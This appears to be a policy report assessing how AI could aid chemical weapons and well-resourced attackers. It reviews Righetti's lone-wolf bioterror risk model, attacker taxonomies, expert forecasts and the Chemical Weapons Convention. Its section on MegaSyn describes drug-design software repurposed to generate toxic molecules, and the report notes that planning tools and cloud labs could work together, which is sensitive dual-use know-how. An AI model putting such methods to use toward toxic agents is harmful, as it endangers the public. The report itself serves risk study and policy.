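# How AI could aid chemical weapons and well-resourced attackers, beyond lone pathogen attacks

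## Weapons, attackers and what AI assistance means

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure through poison, disease, radiation or nuclear explosion. Making one usually takes trained people, scarce materials, suitable premises and time. General-purpose AI systems, which answer questions and carry out long tasks in almost any field, might reduce some of those requirements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with input from more than 100 experts, records that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies could not rule out, based on their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A novice here means someone with at most an undergraduate education in science and no training in weapons.

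Much of the public analysis of this danger rests on one scenario, in which one person or a small group with no sponsor uses AI to engineer a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti (2025) analysed this scenario in detail in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. This lone-wolf epidemic model leaves out chemical weapons, as well as organisations with money, laboratories and trained scientists, whether or not a government backs them. How much these omissions matter depends on what the other weapons can do, who might use them, and how much AI would help them.

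### What limits the harm from each weapon

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and a single one can destroy much of a city. The number of deaths depends on the size and location of the explosion. Nuclear weapons are rare mainly because very few states can produce the material at their core. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people immediately, and most of the damage would come from contaminated ground, evacuation and fear.

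A chemical weapon poisons the people it reaches, so it does more harm when there is more poison and more people are within range. It does less harm as the poison disperses or breaks down, people escape, and doctors treat those exposed. Attackers need a new supply of poison for each further attack.

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms, or the toxins that organisms produce, and what limits their harm varies. If the disease passes from person to person, the size of the outbreak depends little on how much material the attacker has. It depends mainly on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in all, so an R of 0.5 gives two. If R is 2, the tenth round of infection alone contains 1,024 people for every person infected at the start. Growth stops only when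 immunity, vaccines or changed behaviour bring R below 1.

Anthrax bacteria can kill people who take them in, but in practice those people do not infect others, so an anthrax attack, like a chemical one, harms only those directly exposed. Weapons with this limit are called non-contagious weapons. They include nerve agents and some biological weapons, such as anthrax and toxins, while other biological weapons are contagious.

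The line is based on how harm grows, which does not determine how large the harm will be. A virus that spreads poorly may hurt almost nobody beyond its first victims, and Righetti uses the word "epidemic" only when a transmissible disease causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Conversely, Righetti cites a 1993 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress, in which deaths from a very large anthrax attack on Washington, DC reached the same order of magnitude as a pandemic.

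### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its first article, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Article I General Obligations*, commits member states never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. They must also destroy their existing stocks and production plants, and they may not use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that any toxic chemical, or any ingredient of one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers even toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet. Toxins come under both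 this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the treaty by verifying the destruction of weapons, receiving declarations of trade in listed chemicals, and carrying out inspections. Any member can ask it to make a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, according to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

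All 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents declared by eight states have been destroyed, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Undeclared weapons are harder to eliminate. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year, yet Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In August 2026, nearly two years after Assad's fall, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Koblentz also reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

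### Threat models and five tiers of attacker

An analyst needs a threat model to say anything definite about risk. A threat model specifies the attacker, the weapon, how the attacker obtains it, and how it leads to harm. The harm need not come from an attack. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. In the threat model for that case, a state programme makes a non-contagious biological weapon itself and releases it by accident.

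Righetti sorts biological threats by the same four parts. The weapons fall into five classes:

- pathogens that could cause an epidemic
- weaponised bacteria such as anthrax
- lesser bacteria, viruses and toxins
- agents that attack crops
- novel agents that could cause a global catastrophe, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules

An attacker might make the agent, get it from a supplier, take it from nature or steal it. Harm can then come from deliberate use, an accident, a threat made to extract concessions, or some other way of exploiting possession of the agent. Attackers fall into five tiers.

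| Tier | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with relevant PhDs | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
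| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, plausibly with state affiliation | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team from industry and academia, probably with state affiliation | State of the art | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

The budget bands overlap, which is consistent with past spending. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, by the estimate Righetti uses. South Africa's government spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme, and Iraq's spent about $80 million. The figures cover different weapons, so the comparison is loose, but a rich cult and a modest state programme fall in the same range. The Soviet programme cost an estimated $35 billion, well above the top of the highest band.

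*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a newer, more detailed scheme for describing attackers. It is written for developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot recall. The scheme rates an attacker separately on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the weapon's field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all, which allows 12,500 different profiles.

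Zhang's scheme draws finer distinctions among attackers with little money, while Righetti's does so among well-funded ones. Zhang has three money bands below $1 million, where Righetti has one range for all individuals. The lower bands matter because nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in Western Europe in Oftedal's 2015 analysis, on which Zhang draws, cost less than about $50,000. But Zhang's top band starts at $10 million and has no ceiling, so Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union get the same score for money. Zhang calls that band preliminary because data on expensive operations are sparse. Righetti's tiers are more useful for studying funded groups and states.

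Zhang's scheme better describes attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in another. One profile is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory, several months to spend and less than $1,000. This person's training is close to Righetti's second tier, but their budget is below the first. Zhang suggests that AI would add little to what such a person knows but might help more with planning. A test that measured only how well a model fills gaps in a novice's knowledge would miss any help with planning.

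### Uplift, the floor and the ceiling

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success due to AI. It is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out a certain attack from 2% to 5%, an uplift of 3 percentage points. It raises a state programme's chance of carrying out the same attack from 70% to 80%, an uplift of 10 points. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of deaths if it happens. If a successful attack kills 500 people on average, AI adds 15 expected deaths to each attempt by the novice and 50 to each attempt by the state.

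Comparing ratios reverses the ranking, since AI multiplied the novice's chances by 2.5 and the state's by only about 1.14. The ranking also depends on how often each of them tries. If there are twenty novice attempts for every state attempt, AI adds 300 expected deaths through novices and 50 through the state. People who disagree about who gains most from AI often disagree about which of these quantities to compare.

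It also matters whether "success" means completing one stage of an attack or the whole attack. Righetti considers an AI system that would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%. That is an uplift of 10 percentage points on one stage, and an attacker must still complete the others. If an attack has three independent stages and an attacker has a 10% chance at each, the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. Raising the chance at one stage to 50% lifts the total to only 0.5%, while raising it to 50% at all three lifts the total to 12.5%. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed similarly described defences as layers, where removing all of them together helps an attacker far more than removing any one.

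The baseline, "without AI", normally means with the internet, textbooks and other existing tools. Researchers try to measure how much AI adds to it in uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with similar people who do not. The result depends on who the participants are, how long they have and what the comparison group may use. As Zhang points out, two laboratories that assume different attackers are measuring from different baselines.

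AI can produce uplift by raising the floor, which means giving existing capabilities to people who lack them, as when a novice learns an established laboratory skill. It can also raise the ceiling by giving the most capable attackers abilities that nobody had before, as when a state laboratory designs a weapon that its own experts could not have conceived. Righetti, who takes the distinction from Sandbrink (2023), focuses on the floor because the attackers in the lone-wolf epidemic model have few resources.

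The distinction between floor and ceiling is not the same as the one between individuals and organisations, though. A wealthy cult with chemists but no weapons experience also gains when the floor rises, and it has the money and premises to use what it learns. A state programme might only do familiar work faster or at lower cost. Neither term describes this well, but it is still uplift if the programme would otherwise have run out of time or money.

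### Where the lone-wolf epidemic model sits

Righetti's taxonomy has five tiers of attacker, five classes of biological weapon, four ways of obtaining a weapon and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. The lone-wolf epidemic model considers only individuals (two of the five tiers) who make an epidemic pathogen and use it deliberately, so it covers two of the 400. Adding chemical weapons as a sixth class would bring the total to 480, and the model would cover none of the 80 new combinations.

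These counts measure variety and are a poor guide to danger. Some combinations cover almost no plausible cases, such as a lone novice stealing an organism that nobody has yet built. The total also depends on how finely attackers are categorized. Replacing the five tiers with Zhang's 12,500 attacker profiles would turn the 400 combinations into a million, though the actual threats would be the same. Each combination's share of expected deaths matters more. Two of the 400 combinations could in principle account for most of those deaths, if epidemics are deadly enough and lone attackers gain enough from AI, or they could account for only a small part.

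Righetti writes that the same AI capabilities could also do harm in ways outside the model, through chemical weapons and help to better-resourced groups, and that the report's estimates might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such systems.

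## The case for putting lone attackers and epidemics first

The case for concentrating on those two combinations rests on expected deaths. An epidemic can kill millions of people, so a small rise in its probability can matter more than a large rise in the probability of a lesser attack. Very few people could start an epidemic today. If AI gave that ability to even a small share of the world's science graduates, the number of capable people would rise enormously. A government laboratory may not need the help. Righetti turns this argument into a numerical estimate.

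### Six quantities multiplied together

The model estimates expected deaths per year as a product:

people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The model starts with the number of people in the world who have a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt. It narrows this to the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, then removes those who would be stopped by obstacles outside the laboratory, such as police detection and suppliers that screen DNA orders. The last three quantities are the share of the remaining people who would spend at least a month trying in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the average death toll if it does.

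Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups. The arrows in the table point from the baseline to the value in the main AI scenario.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, not stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
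| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. (The summary tables in Righetti's report label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the chapter behind them gives these figures as the shares who get through.)

The evidence for these numbers is uneven. Statistics on degrees and wealth support the head counts, and there are centuries of records on natural epidemics, but experts disagree sharply about whether a novice could make a virus. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

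The share who would try is even harder to estimate. Past attempts at biological weapons suggest about 0.01 people per million per year among science graduates. Plots against US presidents, which Righetti uses as a comparison for rare violent intent, suggest about 0.1. The model uses 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

The chance of an epidemic is the product of three estimates: 40% that some known virus could cause one, 50% that the attacker would pick it, and 80% that it would then spread. This gives 16%, which Righetti rounds to about 20%.

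Multiplying shares in this way is exact if each one assumes success at every earlier stage, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out in a similar model of AI misuse. Righetti therefore sets the share not stopped higher than it would be for novices in general, because someone capable and stubborn enough to make a virus is probably better than most at the rest of the plan.

### What AI changes in the estimate

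The main AI scenario has two conditions. First, a three-month controlled trial using influenza as the test virus shows the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates. Second, graduates with AI produce attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The scenario also assumes that nobody adds safeguards in response.

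Under those conditions, the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $100 billion at the value the US Federal Emergency Management Agency places on a life. If AI also helped attackers identify a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year.

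AI also changes who is most likely to attack. In the table's central figures, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of attacks in the baseline but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for about 60%. So even in this model, most of today's risk comes from experts, and novices become the main source only once AI helps them.

Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's doubling of the share of non-PhDs who would try, which assumes that people are more willing to attempt something if they expect to succeed. Without that change, the central figures give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Righetti leaves the share not stopped at 26%, assuming that AI improves attack planning but also brings less able people through the laboratory stage, and that these effects roughly cancel.

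### Why the central figures do not multiply to the totals

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 26,000, compared with the published 14,000.

The difference arises because Righetti gives each quantity a range of values and combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, a technique that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also recommends. The computer draws one value at random for each quantity, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The published total is the median, or middle, result.

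Many of the ranges are heavily skewed, so a few very large values pull the average far above the median. Deaths in an epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that the model often uses, the median is 1 million and the average about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in the model is therefore close to an average. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, much nearer to the published total. Medians of separate groups also don't generally add up to the median of the total. The estimated yearly chances of an attack are 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others, which add up to 0.5%, but the combined estimate is 1%.

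This matters for comparisons with other threats, because expected deaths are an average. For a lognormal distribution as wide as Righetti's results, the average is about four times the median. That would put expected deaths at roughly 8,000 a year in the baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. Using the average strengthens the case for putting epidemics first, but the case then depends mostly on rare, enormous outbreaks, which are the least understood kind.

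### How other forecasters compare

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, with AI | Expected deaths a year, baseline | Expected deaths a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
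| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning before answering, which may have drawn their estimates towards it. Individual answers varied widely, and some people's ranges did not overlap. The experts also saw less effect from AI, with their median for expected deaths rising by only 2,000. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". Another considered raising their estimate of the share of people who would try, but decided this was too speculative.

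A larger group answered similar questions without seeing Righetti's estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The latter estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers.

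These forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks, and they are not limited to lone attackers. The baselines of 0.15% and 0.3% are too imprecise to support the conclusion they would imply, that lone attackers cause about half of all large human-caused epidemics. They are also not independent, because Righetti drew on the survey when setting several of the model's quantities.

One of the survey's conditions soon came true. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecasts implied that the risk was then about 1.5%.

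A later panel gave a much lower estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, with the middle half of their answers between 0.005% and 1%. The median fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory trial. That trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a long way since.

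When the panel considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, its median forecast rose to 0.7%, roughly twice the earlier figure. In Righetti's model, a gain of only 10 percentage points corresponds to a sevenfold increase. The comparison is rough because the trial covered component skills and the forecasts include accidents. Still, the forecasters differ more about what AI would add than about the risk without it.

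Some surveys give much higher figures for broader dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks put the chance of catastrophic harm from them between 2025 and 2030 at 21%, which would be about 4.6% a year if the risk were constant. But the category includes malware and autonomous weapons, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, so the figure can't be compared with the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the verbal probability bands of UK intelligence assessments instead of a single percentage, and treats the effect of AI on biological terrorism as especially uncertain.

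### Why epidemics rather than smaller attacks

Righetti argues separately for putting lone attackers and epidemics first, because an estimate for one scenario cannot show that it matters more than the others. Past epidemics killed about 300,000 people on average, according to research the report cites, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million deaths from COVID-19. Raising the yearly chance of an average epidemic by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year.

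This assumes that a deliberate epidemic would be about as deadly as a natural one. It might be less deadly, if attackers choose whatever is easiest to make, or deadlier, because they are trying to do harm. The average is also sensitive to the worst cases. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The average of 300,000 is lower still, about an eighth of the figure in the model.

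The argument holds even at that lower figure. An attack with a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic that kills 300,000 people would kill 60,000 on average, far more than any terrorist attack so far.

Righetti thinks smaller attacks are unlikely to be frequent enough to make up the difference. Between 1970 and 2019 biological terrorism killed nine people, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letters. Exceeding 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people, and society would strengthen its defences after the first few. There are also far fewer ways to kill 300,000 people than to kill 100. Someone who wants to kill 100 can use explosives, so AI help with an unconventional weapon might only replace one mass killing with another.

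However, the calculation depends on the figure of 100 deaths per attack. One attack every ten years that killed 10,000 people would also produce 1,000 expected deaths a year. Smaller attacks therefore remain a minor risk only if non-contagious weapons almost never kill thousands. Righetti grants one exception, a mass release of anthrax, but thinks only groups with at least moderate resources could carry it out. The calculation also excludes chemical weapons, because the nine deaths come from biological terrorism alone.

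The argument also relies on the low death tolls of past attacks to assess non-contagious weapons, but on the death tolls of natural epidemics to assess deliberate ones, which no terrorist has ever caused. There is a good reason for this difference, since a contagious disease can spread without further help from the attacker. But if AI could make an unprecedented epidemic possible, it might also make an unprecedented non-contagious attack possible, and the past record would then be a poor guide to both.

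Attackers' aims also matter. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, and Righetti suggests that such groups may avoid contagious weapons because these could kill their own side. A lone attacker has fewer allies to protect. This is a reason to associate epidemics with lone attackers, but equally a reason to expect organised groups to choose the weapons that the model leaves out.

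### Why novices rather than abler attackers

If someone is already likely to succeed, AI can't improve their chances by much. Righetti cites a 2024 assessment in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of making a dangerous virus, highly skilled individuals 55–75%, and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. On those figures, there is room for AI to add at least 95 percentage points to a novice's chances, but no more than 45 to a skilled individual's and 60 to a group's.

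These are upper limits on how much AI could help, and the actual gain may be far smaller. In Righetti's own AI scenario, the biology PhDs gain 20 percentage points and the science graduates only 10. The graduates contribute more to the total because they outnumber the PhDs by more than 130 to one. Novices therefore get priority largely because there are so many of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to states and funded groups, because a few of them could make a large difference if they were likely to try and could do great harm.

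Novices also tend to give up. Righetti estimates that, of the people who try for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Yet survey answers imply that 63% of successes among science graduates would come from people who persist for at least a year. AI would have to help novices within three to six months to make much difference overall. An organisation that pays its scientists is less likely to lose them so soon.

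The comparison also covers only making a known virus. A capable group might gain little from help with something it can already do, but much more from help with a weapon it could not make on its own. Such help could increase the harm from a successful attack even if the group's chance of success stayed the same.

### The limits Righetti sets

Righetti chose a narrow scenario to study it in depth, and says that anthrax and state misuse of biology need separate analysis. Righetti also warns that crossing the AI thresholds might be an early sign of a trend towards systems that could design still more dangerous pathogens. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, since even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year compete for attention with natural pandemics and other global health problems.

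The estimate is not necessarily a lower bound. The AI-assisted figure assumes no new safeguards, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. The model's estimate for lone attackers could also be too high, as the lower end of its range allows. If the estimate is about right, it is a minimum for the biological risk from unrestricted AI systems with these abilities, and any risk from chemical weapons is additional.

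## The case for treating chemical weapons as a separate danger

Righetti set chemical weapons aside to study epidemics in depth. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work in general has become too narrow in the same way, and that chemical weapons, improvised explosives, non-contagious biological agents, terrorist groups and states get much less scrutiny than pandemics. Writing in *Time* in February 2026, they accept that AI has made it easier to start a pandemic, and they welcome the attention companies pay to that danger. They describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a government building beside the White House in 2023 to show officials how far a chatbot had helped him towards a pandemic pathogen.

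People who want chemical weapons treated as a separate danger make four main claims. AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone attacker with a virus. Chemical weapons involve different technical work, so they need their own safety tests. Smaller attacks can still kill many people and devastate communities. And somebody who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be practising for a biological one, so safety systems that react only to the worst threats will miss the early warning signs.

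### How well the four claims hold up

Chemical evaluations have received relatively less attention than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hersman and Nelson point out that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. The difference was still visible in November 2026. The developers of an AI model called Beam assessed biological risk with several kinds of evidence, including human trials, but used a multiple-choice test to assess chemical knowledge (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

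Governments have been less one-sided than AI companies. Hersman and Nelson mention that Britain's 2025 defence review gives priority to both chemical and biological defence, and the imbalance they describe is mostly in how AI companies test their models. Whether that imbalance is a mistake is a matter of judgement, because someone who thinks epidemics account for nearly all expected deaths would want most of the testing to be about epidemics.

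The claim about technical work is broadly sound. A chemical attacker has to make or obtain all the poison they use, and making it is a job for chemists, with different materials, equipment and dangers from those of a virology laboratory. Hersman and Nelson slightly overstate the difference when they call the steps "entirely different", since any attacker needs money, secrecy and a plan. But a model that is good at virology problems might be better or worse at chemistry, and only testing it on chemistry would show which.

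The claim that smaller attacks matter is partly a value judgement. Expected deaths leave out fear, long-term injury and the disruption of a city, all of which people can reasonably care about. Hersman and Nelson also make the factual claim that the neglected threats are more probable, and the historical record supports them. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) cites a database with roughly 200 uses of chemical agents by terrorists, whereas no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. However, at least 90 of those cases involved toxic industrial substances. The record therefore shows that chemical terrorism happens fairly often without AI, but it is little help in estimating how much more of it AI would cause.

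Hersman and Nelson offer no evidence for their claim about early warning, which is a prediction about how attackers behave. People who want to kill on a large scale plausibly consider several weapons. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, for example, both pursued chemical weapons and anthrax. But Righetti suggests that groups like al-Qaeda may avoid contagious weapons, in which case their chemical research would not signal a coming epidemic.

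The value of the warning also depends on how many biological attackers first ask an AI model about chemical weapons, and how often companies notice. Suppose a fifth of would-be biological attackers did so, and companies recognised half of those enquiries. Monitoring for chemical misuse would then identify a tenth of the biological attackers. These numbers are invented, and the true figure could be close to zero, but a company that already monitored for chemical misuse to prevent chemical attacks would get any warning with little extra effort.

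Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to pool what they know. Governments have classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups, while companies understand their own models and can see suspicious behaviour by users. The essay proposes partnerships staffed by people with security clearance who could examine both kinds of information. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) also calls for cooperation across sectors and a research agenda on how AI changes these threats.

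### Where AI could help with chemistry

A chemist who wants a substance with a certain property has to choose a molecule, work out how to make it, make it and test it. Drug companies and universities now use AI at every stage. The same tools matter for weapons because poisons and medicines are both molecules that act on the body.

General-purpose models such as chatbots help mainly by finding and combining information. Much of this information is already online, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the models let novices find it and apply it to their own problem faster than a search engine would. Some models can also give advice based on live video or sound. They can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by working in a laboratory.

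Chemistry is a hard subject for these models, though. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that experiments can depend on conditions that chemists rarely control or write down, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's air. Chemists also learn to anticipate problems in ways they find hard to put into words. Models cannot learn these things from text if nobody has written them down. The data that do exist are very uneven. In the collection of chemistry text that the paper examines, the largest dataset is about three million times the size of the smallest.

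More specialised tools predict toxicity. Trained on measurements of known substances, they learn which molecular features tend to go with toxic effects, then estimate the toxicity of untested molecules. Drug developers use the estimates to discard dangerous candidates early. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group that spent 2025 on the subject, someone could in principle use the same models to look for harmful substances instead. That search would leave no trace in a laboratory.

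Other tools plan how to make a molecule. A common approach, called retrosynthesis, starts from the desired molecule and works backwards, step by step, to simpler ingredients. Alampara and colleagues cite research in which one type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks gave tens of thousands of possible solutions, while five types of reaction gave about 10²². That is too many to search one by one, so software has to learn which steps are promising. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* covers models that learn from recorded reactions, including some that treat the problem like language translation, converting the finished product into its ingredients. Researchers have started to combine such models with explicit rules of chemistry, partly to make the proposed routes more feasible.

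Automation extends this help to physical work. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. The OPCW's working group cites a RAND paper that found 15 organisations running such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. Some self-driving laboratories accept remote users too. In principle, a customer who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could have a complex molecule designed and made without touching any chemicals.

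### The MegaSyn study

A widely cited study from 2022 demonstrated how AI bears on chemical weapons. The organisers of a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse its kind of software. King's College London, the university of one of the study's authors, reports in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) that the company's researchers had never thought about the question.

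For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues took MegaSyn, a program the company used to design drugs, and made it favour toxicity, which it normally penalises. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules, some of which the program rated as more toxic than VX. The researchers were uneasy about the result and didn't narrow down the list or make any of the substances. They published a commentary and briefed White House officials.

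The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic. The program estimated toxicity from patterns in existing data, and such estimates can be wrong, especially for unfamiliar molecules. Even with a correct estimate, an attacker would still need to know how to make the substance, whether it would last in storage, how to survive working with it, and how to harm people with it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, ideas that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought new regulation might be premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in effect that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

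Both could be right, depending on the attacker. Attackers already know of chemicals lethal enough for their purposes, so a novice who cannot make an established nerve agent gains nothing from thousands of alternatives. A state programme with its own chemists and test facilities might gain, for instance, an agent that other countries would be slower to recognise. In this report's terms, MegaSyn is better evidence that AI could raise the ceiling than that it could raise the floor.

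Urbina and his colleagues recommended more ethical training for scientists, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and controlled access to models through an online interface, so that owners could monitor and limit their use. They also worried about the step after design, because many companies make molecules to order and, in their view, that business is poorly regulated.

### What has changed since 2022

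MegaSyn was a specialist program run by experts in drug design. Developers have since added chat interfaces to chemical design software, which lets people with less training use it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also operate specialised tools and laboratory equipment. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little research on how much easier this makes the tools for novices to use, or on how much novices benefit compared with experts.

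Planning software has also become easier to obtain. The OPCW's working group found a mixture of commercial services, programs for large companies and free tools that people can run on their own computers, and some providers check little or nothing about their users. The group also describes agents that coordinate several stages of design and testing, and pursue a goal for long periods while trying different strategies in parallel. MegaSyn only proposed molecules, but the newer systems can take on some of the later planning and practical work, which is the work Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection concerns.

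Many of these uses are at an early stage. Alampara and colleagues judged in September 2025 that many applications of general-purpose models in chemistry were still prototypes, but expected many to mature within a few years. These models have improved considerably since then, so that judgement may already be out of date. Automated laboratories will probably spread more slowly because they need machines as well as software. In March 2026 the OPCW's group found that they were still used mainly in advanced research, but noted that commercial versions were becoming available and that standard modules were replacing custom-built equipment.

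### Misuse, expertise and warning signs

The OPCW's working group, which had 15 members from 14 countries, met three times in 2025 and heard 26 presentations. It concluded that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the tools behind this could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. The group also worries that people could break the rules by accident if they don't know about the treaty or rely too heavily on a program's output.

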